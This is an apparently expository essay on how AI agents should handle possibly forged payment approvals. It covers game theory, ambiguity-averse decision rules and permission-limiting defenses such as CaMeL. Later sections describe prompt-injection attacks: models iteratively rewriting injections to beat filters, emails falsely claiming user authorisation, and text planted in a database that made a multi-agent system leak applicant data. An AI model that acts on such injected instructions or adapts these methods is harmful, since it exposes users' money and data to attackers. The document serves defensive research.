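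The experiment shows that many people adjust their caution to the motives of whoever sets the odds. It can't determine whether an AI agent should do the same, because that depends on how well each rule performs against real attackers. Participants who responded to an ally's motives earned nothing extra by doing so.

### The approval email as a game

The approval email example can be modelled as a game by giving the attacker payoffs too. Suppose that a successful forgery earns the attacker 100, that each attempt costs 2, and that asking the user always exposes a forgery. Suppose also that there are enough would-be forgers for forgeries to continue whenever they are profitable. The agent's payoffs are unchanged: +10 or −190 for paying, +8 or −2 for asking, and 0 for declining.

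If the agent always paid, forgers would make 98 per email and send it many more. If it always asked, forgers would lose 2 per email and stop, but then the agent would do better to pay without asking. Neither policy is stable, so in equilibrium the agent pays on some emails and asks about the rest, in proportions that give neither side a reason to change.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays without asking. A forger's expected profit is 100*p* − 2, which is zero when *p* is 2%. As before, the agent is indifferent between paying and asking when *q* is 1/95. So in equilibrium the agent pays without asking 2% of the time, about 1.05% of these emails are forged, and the agent earns 8 − 10/95, or about 7.9 per email.

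The agent can do slightly better if it commits to a policy in advance and the forgers learn what the policy is. This setup is called a Stackelberg game.

| Policy | Share of emails forged | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: pay on 2%, ask about the rest | 1.05% | 7.89 |
| Commit to asking every time | 0 | 8 |
| Commit to paying on just under 2%, ask about the rest | 0 | about 8.04 |
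| Maxmin with *q* from 0 to 1: decline everything | 0 | 0 |

The maxmin agent gives up 8 per email to protect itself from an attacker who doesn't exist in this game. That attacker would send forgeries even when the agent is certain to catch them, losing 2 each time to waste the user's attention. A saboteur might do that, but the attacker in this game is a thief. If the designer specified how a thief would respond to each policy, the maxmin rule would select asking or something very close to it, but the designer would have to model the attacker to work out those responses.

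The game also shows why an agent can't simply estimate *q* from its own records. An agent that always asks will see no forgeries, but if it concludes that *q* is zero and starts paying, the forgeries will return.

In equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the prize for a successful forgery doubled, the agent would pay without asking on 1% of emails instead of 2%, but the share of forgeries would stay at 1.05%. If the nuisance of asking fell from 2 to 1, the share of forgeries would fall by half. A developer who makes approval requests quicker to answer would therefore reduce attacks as well as save the user time.

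These results depend heavily on the user catching forgeries. A forger breaks even when 2% of attempts succeed, so always asking deters forgers only if the user catches more than 98% of them. Suppose a tired user approves one forgery in twenty. Each forgery then earns 5 on average and costs 2, even when the agent always asks. If the agent can't commit to a policy, then in the new equilibrium it asks the user about roughly 40% of emails and declines the rest. About 41% of emails are forged, and the agent's average payoff is zero, no better than under maxmin. If the agent can commit to asking about slightly under 40% of emails, forging stops being profitable and the agent earns about 3.2.

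### Making attacks unprofitable

Developers can also discourage attackers by finding and fixing flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models this as a race in which the defender first decides how much to spend, and the attacker then decides how hard to look for a flaw. The attacker profits only if it finds the flaw before the defender does, and only until the defender repairs it.

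Let *m* be the rate at which the defender finds flaws before an attack and *μ* the rate of repair after one, so that a successful attack lasts 1/*μ* days on average. The attacker earns *v* per day while the attack lasts, pays *c* for each unit of effort, and gains *r* in speed of discovery from each unit. The first small amount of effort raises the attacker's chance of winning the race by about *r*/*m* per unit, and winning is worth *v*/*μ*. Looking for a flaw is therefore worthwhile only if (*r*/*m*) × (*v*/*μ*) is greater than *c*. The attacker gives up when

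*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr*/*c*

Suppose the right-hand side is 2, the defender finds one flaw every two days on average, and repairs take an average of one day, so the product on the left is 0.5. By Majumdar and Chavan's formula, the attacker then succeeds half the time. If repairs take half a day, that falls to about 29%. If they take a quarter of a day, the attacker doesn't try. Doubling the speed of both discovery and repair would also deter the attacker.

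Full deterrence may still cost more than it saves. Majumdar and Chavan show that, for a given speed of repair, a defender should pay for full deterrence only if raising *m* by one costs no more than *Lc*/(2*vr*), where *L* is the defender's loss per day of a successful attack. This limit falls as the attacker's gain *v* rises, so full deterrence is less likely to be worth the money for targets that attackers value more. At intermediate costs, the defender should buy some protection and accept that attacks will continue.

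The calculation requires the defender to know *v*, *r* and *c*, and an attacker has every reason to conceal them.

### Adversarial risk analysis

David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed adversarial risk analysis in 2009 for defenders who don't know the attacker's payoffs. It follows work by Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, who argued in 1982 that a player should form probabilities about an opponent's moves and maximise expected utility, as with any other uncertainty. They left open where the probabilities should come from. Adversarial risk analysis derives them by solving the attacker's problem many times, with different guesses about what the attacker wants and believes.

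Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe the procedure for an attacker who sees the defender's decision before acting. The analyst first puts probability distributions on the attacker's utilities and beliefs. A computer draws one possible attacker from these distributions and finds that attacker's best response to a given defence *d*. After many draws, the share of simulated attackers who choose action *a* becomes the probability *p*(*a* | *d*). The defender then picks the *d* that maximises

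Σ *p*(*a* | *d*) × *ψ*(*d*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the attacker's possible actions, and *ψ*(*d*, *a*) is the defender's expected utility if she chooses *d* and the attacker chooses *a*.

In the approval email example, suppose the user approves one forgery in twenty and a successful forgery earns 100. The designer doesn't know what an attempt costs, and treats every value from 0 to 20 as equally likely. Forgeries will make up 40% of these emails if forging is profitable, and none of them otherwise. Against an agent that always asks, a forgery earns 5 on average, so the quarter of simulated attackers with costs below 5 will forge. The expected *q* is a quarter of 40%, or 10%, and asking is worth 8 − 19.5 × 0.1, or about 6. Against an agent that always pays, every simulated attacker forges, so *q* is 40% and paying is worth −70. Declining is worth 0, so of these three policies, the agent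 should ask.

The probability of forgery differs between policies. An ordinary risk estimate would be a single value of *q* for all three, which would overstate the danger of asking or understate the danger of paying.

Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty. In the email example, the first is whether the user happens to catch a particular forgery. The second is what the attacker gains, spends and believes. The third is how the attacker makes decisions, since some may calculate a best response while others reuse whatever worked last month. The analyst can weight these ways of deciding by probability, for instance by giving one-third to each of three.

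The analysis is harder when the two sides act without seeing each other's choices. The attacker's best action depends on what it expects the defender to do, which depends on what it thinks the defender expects. Banks and colleagues suggest following this chain for as long as the analyst has useful information, then using a distribution that assumes as little as possible. They acknowledge that all versions of the method take considerable effort. Analysts have applied it to routing convoys past ambushes and protecting ships from pirates, where a defender may have time for a long analysis of a few decisions.

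### Spam filters that expect to be fooled

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) applies the same approach to classifiers. It demonstrates the problem with a standard spam filter that learns which words are common in spam and which are common in legitimate mail. When a simulated spammer added one word typical of legitimate mail to each spam message, the filter's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam it let through rose from 19% to 50%.

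A filter designed for attackers who alter their messages has to account for what a message may have been before it was changed. Suppose there are 500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages, and the word "minutes" appears in 100 of the legitimate ones and, before any attack, in 5 of the spam ones. An ordinary filter would give a message containing the word about a 95% chance of being legitimate. Now suppose that simulated spammers add the word to 40% of the remaining 495 spam messages. The word then appears in 203 spam messages, and the probability that a message containing it is legitimate falls to 100/303, or 33%. Similarly, the word "approved" in a payment email should count for less as evidence because anyone can type it.

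The 40% has to come from a model of the spammer. *Adversarial classification* (2018) assumes that a spammer weighs the gain from getting a message through against the cost of changing it, and has an unknown appetite for risk. The filter draws many such spammers at random and calculates which changes each would make. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) points out that this is harder than ordinary classification because the filter never receives the original message. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues reduce the work needed for large models by simulating the attacks during training. The result resembles adversarial training, except that the attacks come from a model of what attackers want.

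The spammer in the demonstration could only add one word. Someone writing to an AI agent can send any text, and may be able to plant instructions in several documents that the agent will read together. A simulated attacker can only choose among actions that the analyst has thought of or that a program can search, so the method becomes less reliable as the real attacker's options multiply.

### What if the model is wrong?

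Attackers' aims are often unknown. Rios Insua and colleagues note that they range from making money to damaging a reputation or causing deaths. Sometimes a very rough guess about these aims is good enough. Suppose the user catches every forgery and the agent always asks. A thief stays away, but a saboteur who enjoys wasting the firm's time might raise the share of forgeries to 90%. Asking is then worth 8 against the thief and −1 against the saboteur, so it is better than declining unless the probability of facing the saboteur exceeds 8/9, or about 89%. When the consequences are worse, as when an attacker wants to delete a hospital's records, the decision might depend on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

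An equilibrium also requires the two sides to know a lot about each other. The agent arrives at 2% only if it knows what a forgery earns and costs, and the forgers arrive at 1.05% only if they know how much the user dislikes being asked. Banks and colleagues find this common knowledge unrealistic in security, where each side hides what it can. They add that a game may have several equilibria and that people often don't behave as the theory prescribes. Adversarial risk analysis needs less shared knowledge, but it still requires a probability distribution over the attacker's gains and costs. Someone who finds a single value of *q* arbitrary may find that distribution equally arbitrary. In the method's defence, a firm often knows something about what stolen payments are worth and how cheaply a forger can send emails, even when it has no direct evidence about *q*.

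The more serious danger is that an attacker may exploit the model itself. Suppose the agent commits to paying on just under 2% of emails because it believes an attempt costs 2. This policy gains it at most 0.04 per email over always asking. But if an attempt actually costs 1, forging is profitable. If forgeries then rose to half of all emails, an agent that pays on 1.9% of emails would earn about 1.2 on average, while one that always asked would have deterred the forgers and earned 8. Fraudsters already exploit such models. Rios Insua and colleagues give the example of criminals who learn that a very large transaction attracts attention and switch to several smaller ones.

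It is also unclear how many steps ahead the agent should think. If it expects forgers to keep sending a few forgeries whatever it does, with *q* at 0.5%, it should always pay. A forger who anticipates this will send as many forgeries as possible, so an agent that thinks one step further will ask or decline. A forger who anticipates that response will stop, and an agent that expects the forger to stop will go back to paying. The recommendation reverses each time the agent thinks another step ahead, and an agent that stops one step too early pays every forgery it receives. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely think more than two steps ahead outside highly structured games such as chess. But an attacker who can test forgeries on a copy of the agent doesn't need to reason about what the agent will do.

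## The case for limited caution

A maxmin agent that can't rule out any value of *q* declines every payment, while an agent with a mistaken model of the attacker may pay many forgeries. Several decision rules fall between these extremes. They give bad possibilities more weight than expected utility does, but don't base the choice on the worst one alone. Most have a parameter that sets how cautious the agent is.

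### Weighting the best and worst cases

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best results. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, apply this idea to an uncertainty set *C*:

*H*(*f*) = *α* × (min over *P* in *C* of E[*u*(*f*) | *P*]) + (1 − *α*) × (max over *P* in *C* of E[*u*(*f*) | *P*])

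The weight *α* measures pessimism. At 1 the rule is maxmin, and at 0 the agent looks only at the best case.

If the agent knows nothing about *q* in the approval email example, paying is worth −190 at worst and 10 at best, so its score is 10 − 200*α*. Asking scores 8 − 10*α*, and declining scores 0. These scores are the expected utilities from the example with *α* in place of *q*. The agent therefore asks when *α* is between about 1.05% and 80%, and at *α* = 50% it behaves as if half of all approvals were forged. If the evidence shows that *q* is between 0.1% and 10%, the agent acts as if *q* were a fraction *α* of the way up that range, so it asks once *α* passes about 9.6%.

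The weight can stand in for a probability here only because every option does worst when *q* is highest. It can't do so with the two price feeds, where the probability that feed A is right lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A weight of 0.25 gives each feed a score of 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 70 = 60, but no single probability could give both feeds 60, since their expected utilities always add up to 100. The coin toss between them still scores 50, so this agent would rather gamble on one unaudited feed than hedge. With these feeds, the rule favours ambiguity whenever the weight is below one half.

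The axiom that singles out this rule requires an agent to be indifferent between two options whenever their expected utilities have the same minimum and maximum over the set. If these extremes match, an option that does well under almost every model ranks no higher than one that does badly under almost every model. The mathematics is also less settled than it first appeared. Machina and Siniscalchi report a later finding that Ghirardato and colleagues' axioms can hold only when *α* is 0 or 1. In *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020) specify that this applies when the number of possible states is finite.

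### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take account of every model, not just the two extremes. The agent gives each model *P* a probability *μ*(*P*) of being the right one, and scores an option by

*S*(*f*) = Σ *μ*(*P*) × *φ*(E[*u*(*f*) | *P*])

where *φ* is an increasing function. If *φ* is a straight line, this is expected utility with the models averaged together. If *φ* flattens out as utility rises, a model under which the option does badly lowers the score by more than an equally good model raises it. A convenient choice is *φ*(*x*) = −e^(−*ax*)/*a*, where a larger *a* means more aversion to ambiguity. As *a* grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of maxmin.

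Suppose the agent gives a 95% probability to *q* being 0.1% and a 5% probability to it being 10%. The average is about 0.6%, so an expected utility maximiser pays. An agent with *a* = 0.1 asks instead, because it values paying as much as a guaranteed 7.1 and asking as much as a guaranteed 7.9. The agent switches from paying to asking when *a* rises past about 0.063.

Klibanoff and colleagues see the smooth rule's main advantage as that it separates what an agent knows from how cautious it is. When a maxmin agent has a wide uncertainty set, nobody can tell whether it has little evidence or a strong dislike of ambiguity. In the smooth rule, *μ* represents the evidence and *φ* represents the agent's attitude to ambiguity.

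But the rule requires *μ*, a probability for each possible value of *q*. A critic will ask why an agent that has these probabilities doesn't use them to take a weighted average of *q* and act on the result, 0.6%. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a 20% guess about which expert is best informed is much shakier than a 20% chance in a fair lottery, and deserves more caution. This won't persuade anyone who thinks the two probabilities should be treated the same way. In an alternative version by the economist Kyoungwon Seo, which Machina and Siniscalchi describe, an agent that correctly combines the probabilities in two-stage lotteries has to be neutral towards ambiguity. A designer who wants software to combine them correctly therefore couldn't use Seo's version to justify caution.

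### Minimax regret

Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best available option would have yielded. Minimax regret picks the option *f* with the smallest value of

*R*(*f*) = max over *P* in *C* of { max over *g* of E[*u*(*g*) | *P*] − E[*u*(*f*) | *P*] }

where *g* ranges over all the available options. The rule has no parameter for caution and needs no probabilities beyond those in the set. If nothing is known about *q*, the regrets in the email example are:

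| Option | Regret if genuine | Regret if forged | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act (pay) | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Ask the user | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decline | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent asks. Maxmin declines in the same situation because it ignores the lost gain of 8 on genuine approvals, which minimax regret counts.

If nobody is available to ask, the agent does best to randomise. Paying with probability *p* gives an expected regret of 10(1 − *p*) if the approval is genuine and 190*p* if it is forged. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 5%, where both are 9.5. That is only slightly better than always declining, and it could encourage forgers to send more emails. In the game where a successful forgery earns 100 and an attempt costs 2, a forger makes an average profit of 3 per email against an agent that pays 5% of the time.

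Minimax regret can be less cautious than maxmin when the range for *q* is narrower. If *q* is between 0.1% and 1.5%, a maxmin agent plans for 1.5% and asks. The greatest possible regret is 0.85 for paying and 1.81 for asking, so an agent that minimises its greatest regret will pay if it must choose one outright. This is equivalent to comparing the midpoint of the range, 0.8%, with the 1.05% threshold, as a Hurwicz agent with a weight of one half would.

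The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that adding an option can change the decision even if nobody chooses the new option. Suppose the agent can also report the email as fraud, which is worth −20 if the approval is genuine and +15 if it is forged. The best choice against a forgery now yields 15, so the greatest regrets become 205 for paying, 17 for asking, 15 for declining and 30 for reporting. An agent that has to pick a single option will now decline, although it preferred asking before and has learned nothing new about the email. A designer who uses this rule therefore has to choose the list of options carefully.

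### The average of the worst few percent

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is an option's average result over the worst share *k* of outcomes. In finance *k* is often 5%. For utilities, the formula is

CVaR(*f*) = max over *t* of { *t* − E[max(*t* − *u*(*f*), 0)] / *k* }

The best *t* is the utility that separates the worst share *k* of outcomes from the rest, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it. The result is ordinary expected utility when *k* is 100%, and it approaches the utility of the worst outcome with nonzero probability as *k* shrinks towards zero.

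If *q* is known to be 0.5% and *k* is 5%, forgeries make up a tenth of the worst 5% of outcomes, so paying scores 0.1 × (−190) + 0.9 × 10 = −10 and asking scores 7. The rule multiplies the probability of forgery by 20 here, and in general the agent behaves as though that probability were *q*/*k*, up to a limit of 100%. CVaR is equivalent to maxmin over all models that give no outcome more than 1/*k* times its best-guess probability. If the best guess assigns forgeries zero probability, they have no effect on CVaR, however small *k* is.

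The designer also has to decide what counts as one outcome, such as a single email or a whole day. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 approvals a day and forgeries arrive independently. On the worst 5% of days, an average of about 10 approvals, or 1%, are forged. If the agent judges whole days, paying scores about 7,980 and asking about 7,900, so it pays, although it would ask if it judged each email separately. The result reverses if forgeries come in campaigns, with none on most days and 1,000 on one day in 200. Paying then scores −10,000 and asking 7,000. Attackers who find a forgery that works have good reason to send it many times, so the assumption of independence is hard to defend.

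### Relying on an AI that may be hostile

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, use Hurwicz's rule to study when to delegate decisions to an AI. In their main example, a designer must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient who benefits is worth +1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of a group would benefit but not which patients. An AI can use further data, such as scans, to choose whom to treat, but it may either share the designer's aims or be trying to do as much harm as possible. The designer fixes the share of patients to treat, which is easy to audit, and leaves the selection to the AI.

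Suppose 4/9 of the group would benefit from treatment and the AI is allowed to treat 4/9 of the group. At best, the AI can tell from the data who would benefit and treats exactly those patients, for a payoff of 4/9. At worst, it treats only patients who don't benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. If the designer allows it to treat a smaller share *r*, the payoff is *r* at best and −*r* at worst, and treating nobody gives 0 in both cases. On a graph with the worst-case payoff on the horizontal axis and the best-case payoff on the vertical, these points form a straight line with a slope of −1.

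The trade-off has the same slope when most patients would benefit. If 70% would, the safe choice is to treat everyone, which has a payoff of 0.4. Letting the AI leave out 30% of the group raises the best case to 0.7 and lowers the worst case to 0.1. In each example, data that would let a friendly AI replace a bad choice with a good one would let a hostile AI do the reverse, and the possible gain and loss are equal whatever share of patients is treated. A designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should therefore ignore the AI, and one who puts less than half on it should rely on the AI fully.

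Limiting the AI's inputs does improve it. Suppose the designer provides only data that can show a patient is certain to benefit, but can never show that a patient's chance is below one third. The AI may treat one sixth of the group. At best they all benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. At worst each has a one-third chance of benefiting, for a payoff of 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18. The designer now gains three units in the best case for every unit lost in the worst. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, this arrangement scores 1/36, compared with −1/9 for treating 4/9 of the group with unrestricted data.

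Fudenberg and Liang prove that the best limits on the AI's data are lopsided. When a treatment is unlikely to help, the designer should let the AI identify patients who would clearly benefit, but may need to withhold data that would identify patients the treatment would clearly harm. When a treatment is likely to help, the opposite applies. They also find that a cautious designer should rely on the AI first in groups where the chance of benefit is closest to one half, because there the limits protect best against a hostile AI. However, the designer has to know how informative each kind of data could be, and the model doesn't include a way to find out.

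*Friend or Foe* considers an AI that may itself be adversarial. In the approval email example, the agent is on the firm's side but its input may be adversarial, so hiding information from the agent would not serve the same purpose. The graph is still useful for comparing the agent's options by their worst-case and best-case payoffs, which are (0, 0) for declining, (−2, 8) for asking and (−190, 10) for paying. Moving from declining to asking gains 4 units in the best case for each unit lost in the worst, while moving from asking to paying gains only about 0.01. A trusted check therefore secures most of the benefit for the firm at little risk, as restricted data does for the designer.

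*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies a suspect source that is closer to the email. An adviser reports truthfully with a known probability and otherwise may send any message. The agent maximises its expected utility, assuming that an untruthful adviser does as much damage as possible. The best policy is to accept reports within a trusted range at face value and to treat a more extreme report as if it were at the edge of that range. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, the adviser knows the answer, and the agent's penalty is the squared error of the probability it settles on. If the adviser is truthful 90% of the time, the agent should treat a report of complete certainty as 90%. With two possible answers, the agent should ignore an adviser who is truthful less than half the time.

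This limits the harm that any single message can do, and the agent doesn't have to predict how a liar will behave. But an agent usually either makes a payment or doesn't. When the agent has only two actions and no information of its own, Dworczak and Smolin find that the best policy is generally to trust the adviser completely or not at all. The agent also has to know how often advisers are truthful, which for the email is 1 − *q*.

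### Choosing the size of the set from data

Most of these rules need an uncertainty set or a best guess. Klibanoff and colleagues mention disagreement among experts and a 95% confidence interval calculated from past results as ordinary sources for a set of probabilities.

Suppose a firm checked 1,000 past approvals and found 4 forgeries. The 95% confidence interval for *q* runs from about 0.11% to 1.02%, just below the 1.05% threshold, so even a maxmin agent pays. The 99% interval reaches about 1.25%, so the same agent asks. The choice of confidence level therefore also affects how cautious the agent is. The confidence level has its usual meaning only if each approval has the same independent chance of being forged.

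Attackers can break that condition. If the firm has never seen a forgery, 284 genuine approvals are enough to bring the 95% upper limit below 1.05%. A maxmin agent that relies on this limit will then stop asking, so an attacker who waits until then will find it unprotected. More data doesn't help, because a longer record narrows the interval without making the attacker any more likely to repeat past behaviour. The record also leaves out forgeries that nobody noticed.

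In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) give a foundation for the smooth rule and study a special case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That belief is reasonable for equipment failures, but an attacker who changes tactics leaves no fixed probability to discover. A designer can allow for such changes by widening the set of probabilities the agent considers, but past data can't show how much wider it should be.

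### Does one number hide the whole dispute?

If nothing is known about *q*, a Hurwicz agent asks instead of paying once *α* exceeds 1.05%, the same threshold at which an expected utility maximiser switches as *q* rises. A designer who couldn't tell whether *q* was above or below 1.05% now has to decide whether to set *α* above or below it. Someone who found an estimate of *q* arbitrary may well find a choice of *α* worse, because *q* is at least a fact about the world that evidence could bear on. A developer who wants a more obliging product could also lower *α* until the agent stops asking.

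The number has no fixed meaning either. At Ellsberg's urn, an agent with a weight of two thirds that allows for anything from 0 to 60 black balls makes the same choices as a maxmin agent that allows for only 20 to 40, so an observer can't tell whether the agent is moderately cautious about a wide range or extremely cautious about a narrow one. Frick and colleagues work out exactly when two such combinations lead to the same choices, and show that the choices can differ once the agent learns something. Suppose both agents hear that the ball is not yellow and update every model by Bayes' rule. A bet on red that pays 100 is now worth 55.6 to the first and 42.9 to the second, so only the first prefers it to a fair coin toss for the same prize.

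Frick and colleagues solve this by also asking which options the agent considers better beyond dispute, meaning better under every model in the set. Those judgements determine the set, and the agent's remaining choices determine the weight. A designer can follow the same order by first writing down which values of *q* the evidence allows, and only then deciding how pessimistic to be about them. Somebody would then notice if the designer used the weight to make up for a carelessly chosen set.

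Defenders of tunable rules can also reply that the number needn't be arbitrary, because even if designers know little about attackers, they know how much is at stake in an action and whether anyone can undo it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly examines when an AI is aligned enough for a given context.

This reply is partly right, but stakes and reversibility already affect the payoffs. Suppose the bank can recover 90% of the loss from a forged payment, reducing it from 190 to 19. Paying is then better than asking whenever *q* is below about 10.5%. If the evidence puts *q* between 0.1% and 10%, paying is better at every value in that range. The smooth rule, minimax regret, and Hurwicz's rule with any *α* then all lead to paying. CVaR may still lead to asking, because with a *k* of 5% it raises a *q* of 1% to 20%. A designer who also lowered *α* because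 the payment was reversible would be counting reversibility twice.

A separate adjustment is easier to justify when the payoffs leave something out. The table doesn't include what the agent might learn from a small loss, or damage that nobody thought to list. Both omissions make irreversible actions look better than they are. A designer could compensate by using a higher *α* for actions such as deleting archives or publishing private files, choosing the value by considering cases where the right level of caution is fairly clear. That value would still be a judgement, but people could inspect it and apply it consistently across thousands of decisions, which is harder with a separate guess about *q* for each one.

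When a rule responds to the size of the stakes, the designer also has to measure those stakes by everything one attacker could obtain, even when the requests arrive separately. The smooth agent with *a* = 0.1 asks about the original payment but would pay if every payoff were a tenth as large, so an attacker could replace one large forgery with ten small ones. If the agent considers the ten requests together, with the same unknown *q* applying to all of them, their combined payoffs match those of the large payment, and it asks.

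## The case for restricting what the agent can do

Under all the decision rules described so far, the agent's own calculation is the last step before a payment, and an attacker who distorts it gets the money. Security engineers usually assume that some injection will eventually fool the model, so they choose its permissions to limit the harm a fooled agent can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends looking at an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can bring about before an independent decision is required. If an agent can only draft payments for a person to release, that effect is small even if the model is easily fooled.

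Tests with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, support this assumption. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite injections over six rounds, telling it only how often each version worked. PIGuard, a filter designed to detect injections, had stopped every attack in a fixed set when protecting a GPT-4o-mini agent, but the rewritten attacks succeeded in 28% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an attacking model revise emails that falsely claimed the user's authorisation. An email assistant eventually sent an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

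Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested whether a chatbot would reveal secrets in its instructions. Five defences that relied on the model all failed within 277 rounds of ten attacks each. A fixed rule that blocked any reply repeating the instructions held through 15,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing. They also counted a leak only if the reply repeated protected text word for word, so a secret in altered form could have got past the rule without being counted. Still, a fixed rule applies in the same way whatever argument an attacker makes.

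### One worst-case calculation

A designer can do the worst-case reasoning once, before deployment. Let *S* be a set of permissions and *D*(*S*) the most that a completely hijacked agent could lose in a day by using them. The designer picks the *S* that gives the highest expected utility on ordinary work, subject to

*D*(*S*) ≤ *B*

where *B* is the largest daily loss the firm will accept. Calculating *D*(*S*) doesn't require an estimate of *q*, the probability of forgery, because it assumes that the attacker controls everything the agent reads.

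In the approval email example, suppose the firm lets the agent pay only suppliers already in its records, through a bank that can recover 90% of a mistaken payment. The firm then loses 19 to each forgery instead of 190, and, as before, the agent should pay without asking whenever *q* is below about 10.5%. The designer also limits the agent to ten such payments a day, so that the firm can lose at most 190 a day to forgeries.

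A maxmin agent that can't rule out any value of *q* would decline even these payments, since each is worth −19 at worst. But the designer has already allowed for a day on which all ten approvals are forged, so the agent doesn't need to assume the worst again for each email. It can act on its best estimate of *q*. Even if that estimate is badly wrong, the firm loses at most 190 that day.

Something other than the model has to enforce the limits. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), researchers ran an agent inside a compartment controlled by seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the program that controls access to a computer's resources). They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks in which some of the material agents read contains injections. The model always saw the full list of functions, but in one version the kernel let it call only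 those the task needed. Fewer attacks succeeded in that version, and because the prompt was the same in both, the kernel's limits must have made the difference.

Restricting an agent makes it less versatile. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, who say their designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

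### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that sets separate limits for each task. In an example from Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

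First, a language model that sees the user's request but not the email writes a short program. The program fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, then runs it. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a second language model, which reads the email but has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.

These two steps follow a design that Willison proposed in 2023. An injection in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program had no access to the email. But the injection can make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the message to the attacker.

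CaMeL deals with this by having its interpreter label each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the email inherits the email's label. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or blocks the call based on its contents and the labels. In the example, the policy allows the message only if the address is on a trusted list. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

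CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the relevant call, so it may detect a missing approval only after hours of work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. If the program would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, for example, the system detects the fault and has the model repair the program.

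### What CaMeL guarantees

Under the guarantee defined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), untrusted text may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models such systems mathematically and gives a noninterference theorem, which limits how untrusted input can affect trusted results. The argument depends on the labels at the time of the policy check, so protection fails if somebody has wrongly marked a source as trusted.

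The guarantee alone doesn't solve the approval email problem. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice once the manager has approved it, the program needs one branch for paying and another for not paying. A forged approval triggers the first branch, so the firm loses the money even though the attacker has added nothing to the program. To prevent this, the policy must also require that the approval come from a trusted source, such as the firm's own approval system.

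The protection can also fail when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searched a database, a second summarised the results, and a third sent the summary to a co-worker. The second agent put the summary into its instructions to the third, which treated all its instructions as trusted. Text planted in the database could therefore make the third agent send job applicants' data to an outsider.

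In a larger test with five models, attackers achieved their goal in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. No attack succeeded against a revised version that passed instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

### Task completion with and without CaMeL

Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that agents completed without an attack, and the percentage of attack cases in which the rewritten injections succeeded.

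| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 | 38.6 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 52.4 | 0.0 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but reduced task completion by 25 to 51 percentage points. That tradeoff looks much better for GPT-4o-mini, which was easy to fool, than for Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted most of these attacks on its own. A more capable attacker might change that comparison.

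*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, also reports a large loss in task performance. In its test, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system. These results don't support an earlier survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which described CaMeL's task performance as "comparable".

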